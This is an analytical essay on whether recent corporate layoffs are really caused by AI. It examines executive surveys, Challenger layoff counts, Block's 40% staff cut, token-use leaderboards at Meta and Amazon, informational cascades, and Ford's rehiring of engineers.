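|---|---|
| Made low to moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
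| Made large job cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Made large job cuts because of AI it had put to use | 2% |

In Davenport and Srinivasan's figures, large workforce cuts in anticipation of AI were about ten times as common as large cuts from its actual use (21% against 2%). They concluded that the ratio was thirty to one, and Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* repeats that claim. They divided 60% by 2%, but the 60% includes small cuts and the 2% doesn't.

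Even so, it is hard to believe that 60% of organisations had cut jobs because of AI. At about the same time, more than 90% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had not affected their employment. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 14% of respondents reported that AI had reduced their workforce over the previous year. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, because an executive who cut jobs in anticipation of AI could truthfully answer that AI itself had not affected employment. But wording can't easily explain a gap this large. Davenport and Srinivasan's survey is therefore decent evidence that large cuts usually come before the technology, but it is not a reliable measure of how many firms have made them.

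Executives also cut fewer jobs than they expect to. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI-related job cuts within a year, but less than half that share later reported any. For the coming year, 39% expect cuts. The earlier overestimate is a reason to discount a survey by the consultancy Mercer, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, in which 99% of chief executives expected AI to bring at least some cuts within two years.

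### Counting the layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of the total, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). They blamed it for 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

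Announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% over the same eleven months, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Much of that fall came from the federal government, which had made huge cuts the year before, but the total outside government still fell by roughly 23%. The count can't show whether AI added new layoffs while other causes faded, or whether employers gave AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

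The cuts blamed on AI are also small compared with ordinary job losses. They averaged 13,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

A few announcements can greatly change the monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI. In November 2026 employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October. The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble announced that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, mainly through automation, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts in November, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. The company's plan therefore probably accounts for much of the jump, and because the plan runs until 2030, most of the people affected may still have their jobs.

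In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, notes that insurers and makers of consumer goods, as well as technology companies, now blame AI for job cuts and connect it to long-term plans. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest figure on record.

Some companies that blame AI for layoffs mean that they need money to pay for AI, so the jobs could disappear even if AI never did any of the work. DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* reports that Amazon's finance chief attributed 16,000 layoffs in January 2026 to reducing costs while spending more on AI.

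### The Block case

On 26 February 2026, four days after Citrini published its memo about mass layoffs, the payments company Block announced it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Block, which owns Square and Cash App, was profitable and growing. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better. He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (Maruf, 2026, *Block lays off nearly half its staff because of AI*). Block's shares rose by as much as 24%.

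Dorsey had been considering the decision since at least December, so Citrini's memo didn't prompt it. Block also had about 18 months' experience with its own AI agent, Goose. According to Observer's *Jack Dorsey Recasts Block as an A.I.-First Company* (2026), Goose saved engineers eight to ten hours a week and had been on course to save 25% of employees' time across the company in 2025. In an interview for Estrada's *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (2026), Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, put the gain per engineer since September at 40%.

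However, these gains are too small to explain the cut that Block made. If AI saved a quarter of everyone's time and Block used all of that time to cut jobs, 7,500 people could do the work of 10,000. If everyone, not only engineers, produced 40% more, about 7,100 could (10,000 / 1.4). Block kept just under 6,000. At least 1,100 jobs must have gone for other reasons, such as earlier over-hiring, a decision to do less, or an expectation that AI would keep improving. Dorsey gave the last of these reasons when he wrote that the tools' capabilities were "compounding faster every week".

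Over-hiring probably contributed too. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and later grew to about 13,000. Dorsey admitted he had hired too many people during the pandemic, by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said he had corrected this in 2024.

Ahuja told doubters to look at gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1m in 2025. Block expected about $2m in 2026, but the layoffs account for most of that increase. With 60% as many employees, the same gross profit works out to 67% more per employee, and Block's forecast of 18% growth in gross profit accounts for the rest (1.67 × 1.18 ≈ 2).

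In the third quarter, Block's gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, close to the growth rate before the layoffs, and its adjusted operating income nearly doubled to $923m, according to CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026). Losing 40% of its staff did not visibly hurt the business within two quarters. This could be because AI took over their work, or because Block never needed so many people. Part of the growth came from lending, and losses on loans and other money owed to Block rose by 66%.

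Dorsey had said he wanted one large cut to spare employees repeated rounds. Reports of a second round came in November, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026). Within a week he launched Builderlab, which offers other companies the AI workplace that Block built for itself, so Block now has a commercial interest in persuading people that its layoffs worked.

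### How to tell the explanations apart

Several explanations may be true of the same layoff, but they predict different patterns across many companies.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Cuts fall on tasks that AI has taken over, and output holds up without rehiring |
| Firms expect AI to do it | Cuts come before the tools work, and some firms rehire |
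| Earlier over-hiring | Firms that grew fastest in 2020–22 cut most, even in jobs AI can't do |
| Weak demand | Sales fall first, and firms without AI cut as well |
| Paying for AI | Cuts accompany heavy spending on AI, whatever the employees did |
| A respectable excuse | Firms that mention AI cut no more than similar firms that don't |

Executives have reasons to blame layoffs on AI. Work Forward quotes the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who points out that this sounds better than admitting to protecting profit margins and is politically safer than blaming President Trump's tariffs. Sam Altman, whose company would benefit if AI were replacing workers, said in February 2026 that there was some "AI washing" as well as some real displacement.

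Investors don't reliably reward companies for using AI as an excuse for layoffs, though. Mark Ma, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, studied American companies' announcements of AI-related layoffs over five years and found that the average effect on share prices was close to zero (Ma, 2026, in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*). Executives may still hope for a jump in share price like Block's.

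Weak demand is a poor explanation for the recent American cuts as a whole, since the economy grew in the third quarter of 2026 at its fastest pace in a year. But it may explain cuts at particular firms. Market and economic conditions were still the most common reason employers gave in November, at 33%.

Timing can help too. The Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet object that half of the job losses Brynjolfsson and colleagues had linked to AI had already appeared by June 2023. Firms across the country could not plausibly have reorganised around ChatGPT within about six months of its release. But a firm can freeze hiring in a week if it expects AI to change its work, so the objection weakens the claim that AI was already doing the work much more than the claim that firms were acting in anticipation.

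Researchers could spend two years comparing the job advertisements of companies that blamed AI for job cuts with those of similar companies that didn't blame AI. A company that had really automated the work shouldn't need to advertise the same posts again.

### Quotas and leaderboards

Other companies tried to hasten the changes they expected by getting employees to use more AI. The best-known scheme at Meta came from an employee rather than management. Munis (2026) describes the scheme, a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the top 250 AI users among more than 85,000 staff by tokens used and gave them titles such as "Token Legend".

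Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The average was about 700 million each, and the heaviest user used 281 billion, or 400 times that. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to improve their scores. The leaderboard came down two days after The Information reported on it, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had publicly supported the idea behind it, but the company later told employees to use less AI.

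Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on leaderboards. Some employees responded by having agents do unnecessary tasks, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had told staff these scores wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several employees thought managers were watching anyway.

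Uber also urged its staff to use as much AI as possible, and spent its annual budget for coding tools in four months. It then capped each employee's use. When asked whether this was producing more of the features customers wanted, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, answered, "That link is not there yet." A Bloomberg column republished in Mint treats all three companies as victims of a fad.

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being useful once people have to aim for it. Token use is an especially bad target because tokens are a cost, so rewarding people for using them is like rewarding a sales team for its travel expenses.

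A weekly target for using AI at all is easier to defend. People rarely learn a tool without using it, and many will try one only if someone insists. An employee can meet such a target with a single useful request, but can win a token contest only by using more tokens than everyone else.

These contests also make it harder to measure how fast AI is spreading. SemiAnalysis says burning tokens became fashionable in the first half of 2026, so some of the acceleration that Chatterji and colleagues found early that year may have been busywork, though nobody has shown how much.

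### Why firms copy one another

In 2025 IBM asked 2,000 chief executives about their investments. *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that 64% acknowledged investing in some technologies before they knew the benefit, because of the risk of falling behind. Only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, and 16% had spread across the whole company. The headline overstates the survey's finding, since the 64% is a share of chief executives rather than of AI spending, and the question about falling behind wasn't only about AI.

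In the euro-area experiment, firms planned to invest more in AI when they learned that domestic rivals were doing so. Following rivals can be reasonable for each firm and still lead them all to the wrong decision. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch modelled how this can happen and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose that adopting AI either pays or doesn't, with even odds at the start. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The firms decide in turn, and each sees what earlier firms chose but not their trial results. A firm adopts if it thinks adoption will probably pay, and follows its own trial if the evidence is evenly balanced.

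The first two firms get good results and adopt. The third gets a bad result. Each good result multiplies the odds that adoption pays by 0.7/0.3, and each bad one multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, so the third firm's odds are

(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3,

which is a 70% chance. It should adopt despite its own bad trial.

The fourth firm can work out that the third would have adopted AI regardless of what its own trial showed, so it learns nothing from the third firm's choice. It is therefore in the same position as the third firm and adopts too. Every later firm does the same, so a thousand firms may end up using AI on the basis of two trials.

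If adoption doesn't pay, the first two trials will both be misleading 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both be right 49% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two firms start afresh. The chance that the industry ends up adopting by mistake is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If a hundred firms shared their results and followed the majority, they would almost never be wrong.

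Real firms may have even less evidence. If the first two relied on the same consultant or the same viral essay, their two good results count as only one. The third firm's chance then falls to 50%, and it should follow its own trial. Seeing how earlier projects turned out would also break a mistaken cascade, but companies announce AI projects much more readily than failures.

Doubts may not reach the people in charge. In Ludicity's *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making* (2026), a consultant describes large companies where staff have to say they believe in AI to advance. One executive had written an AI-centred strategy for an organisation with over $2bn in revenue without ever having used an AI tool. The consultant also claims every AI project the team had seen in a year and a half was failing. These are one critic's anecdotes, and companies that hire consultants may have more trouble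 than most.

In a cascade, firms copy others because they think others know something they don't. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations also copy to look legitimate. In their account, managers who don't understand a technology, or can't say what success would look like, imitate organisations that seem successful. A hospital board may want an AI strategy because every respected hospital has one. Evidence that the strategy doesn't save money would end a cascade, but it might matter little to this board.

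In the 1990s, the management scholar Eric Abrahamson argued that consultants, business schools, celebrated authors and the business press compete to offer techniques that make managers look both rational and modern. McKinsey's *Superagency in the workplace* fits this description, since it urges leaders to "advance boldly today to avoid becoming uncompetitive tomorrow" and McKinsey sells advice on how to advance. But suppliers of management ideas can also publish inconvenient evidence, as McKinsey did when it reported that job losses had fallen short of forecasts.

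In 1997 Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller introduced the idea of an "organising vision", a shared picture of what a new information technology is for that sellers, consultants, journalists and users build together. It helps managers explain the technology, justify spending on it and find people to work with. The "AI-first company" is one such vision. Swanson and Ramiller later distinguished managers who ask whether a vision suits their organisation from those who adopt it because others have.

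The token leaderboards look more like a fashion than a cascade, since they spread and fell out of favour within about six months and Meta's heavy users were proud of the cost. Cuts like Block's are harder to classify. Dorsey said he was trying to get ahead of other companies, but any firm that follows him can see Block's layoffs and profits without knowing which work AI actually took over.

### The re-engineering wave

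American companies have been through something similar. In 1990 Michael Hammer, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in Harvard Business Review that they were using computers to speed up bad procedures when they should have been designing new ones. Ford, for example, had redesigned how it paid suppliers and needed only a fraction of the several hundred people who used to do the work. By 1994 more than two-thirds of large American companies had a "re-engineering" programme, and consultants were earning billions from them.

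Many employees came to know "reengineering" as a polite term for layoffs. Hammer later admitted that he had paid too little attention to people. Thomas Davenport, another founder of the movement, wrote an essay called *The Fad That Forgot People*. Three decades later, he surveyed executives about layoffs made in expectation of AI.

Hammer's original advice was sound, and owners of electrified factories had learned much the same lesson. In the fad that followed, companies adopted the name and cut jobs without redesigning the work. American productivity growth also rose markedly after 1995, and many economists credit computers together with reorganised work. So companies can waste a great deal of money imitating one another even when the underlying idea is right. The comparison with AI is limited, because re-engineering changed little between 1990 and 1995, while AI has improved a lot even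 since companies began cutting jobs for it.

### What followed the cuts

In late 2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1bn in annual revenue. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 80% of the companies that had tried AI agents or other autonomous technology said they had cut staff. CIO (2026) reports that most cuts were modest, averaging between 1% and 15% of the workforce. Companies with high returns from the technology cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with low or negative returns.

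This is good evidence against the idea that companies get returns from AI through layoffs. It doesn't show that the layoffs failed, because executives were judging their own returns and some projects were new. It also doesn't show that AI caused the cuts, and Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* calls reductions specifically attributable to AI "elusive". The same page suggests why returns and cuts might not go together. Teams using AI saved about five hours per person a week, but spent most of that time on low-value tasks.

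Ma thinks that AI layoffs do harm by turning the remaining employees against AI. Ma's team analysed millions of employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews in general. Employees were most negative about job security, and their comments about AI became sharply more negative after their company announced AI-related layoffs. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, while managers' optimism about AI in some 10,000 calls with investors had no significant link to productivity.

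Ma concludes that cutting jobs in the name of AI is self-defeating. The evidence that sentiment falls after layoffs is convincing, though some reviewers may have just lost their jobs. The evidence that sentiment affects productivity is weaker, because well-run companies probably have both happier employees and higher productivity, and staff may like AI more where it works.

Ford's reversal is the most striking. In 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from fifteenth in 2023. The column in Mint credits 350 veteran engineers whom Ford had rehired or promoted. Ford had laid off many of them because it believed it no longer needed their skills. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had "mistakenly" assumed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Jim Farley, who had forecast that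 AI would replace half of white-collar workers, was chief executive throughout. Many things affect a carmaker's ranking over three years, so the engineers may not deserve all the credit, but Poon's admission is clear evidence that Ford had expected too much of AI.

Other employers have also changed their minds. Human Resources Director reports research by Careerminds, a firm that supports laid-off workers, in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% for more than half. In the weeks after its layoffs, Block took back only about four people, one of whom had lost the job through a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026).

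### The case for acting early

Companies that move early are easier to defend than these reversals suggest, because most of the discouraging findings are about older technology. IBM published its survey in May 2025, and Gartner ran its own late that year. Since October 2025, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. An executive who bet in 2025 that AI would soon improve enormously was right about the technology, even if the company's first projects failed.

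Learning also takes time, and an organisation that starts late can't easily make up for it by spending more. If an insurer needs three years to reorganise its work around AI and waits until the technology is ready to start, it will be three years behind a competitor that started earlier.

Failed trials may be worth the money. IBM found that 25% of trials succeed. At that rate, if each trial costs $100,000, a company breaks even on average when a success is worth $400,000. A company with thousands of customers could easily gain more than that from one good tool, and it also learns something from the trials that fail.

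The same reasoning gives much less support to early layoffs, because the loss from a mistake isn't limited to the cost of a trial. Suppose that dismissing a team a year early saves W in wages, that AI will be ready to do the work with probability p, and that the company loses C in rehiring and lost business if it isn't. Cutting early pays only if

W > (1 − p) × C.

If a team is paid $1m a year and a mistake would cost $3m, the company should be more than two-thirds sure that AI will be ready before dismissing it. The company also has to pay severance, and it often dismisses the people who could have taught the AI the job or checked its work. A company that was already overstaffed would lose less by cutting early, which may be why Block's gamble has gone better than Ford's.

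Some companies expect a great deal of AI but have chosen to keep their staff. Gustav Söderström, co-chief executive of Spotify, said the company would hold its headcount roughly flat and produce much more, according to Futurism. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors the company didn't really know what its best size would be in future.

Forecasts can also change faster than a company can rebuild a team. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. By May 2026, he was suggesting that it might make workers more productive and increase demand for them, though he still thought it could cause great disruption.
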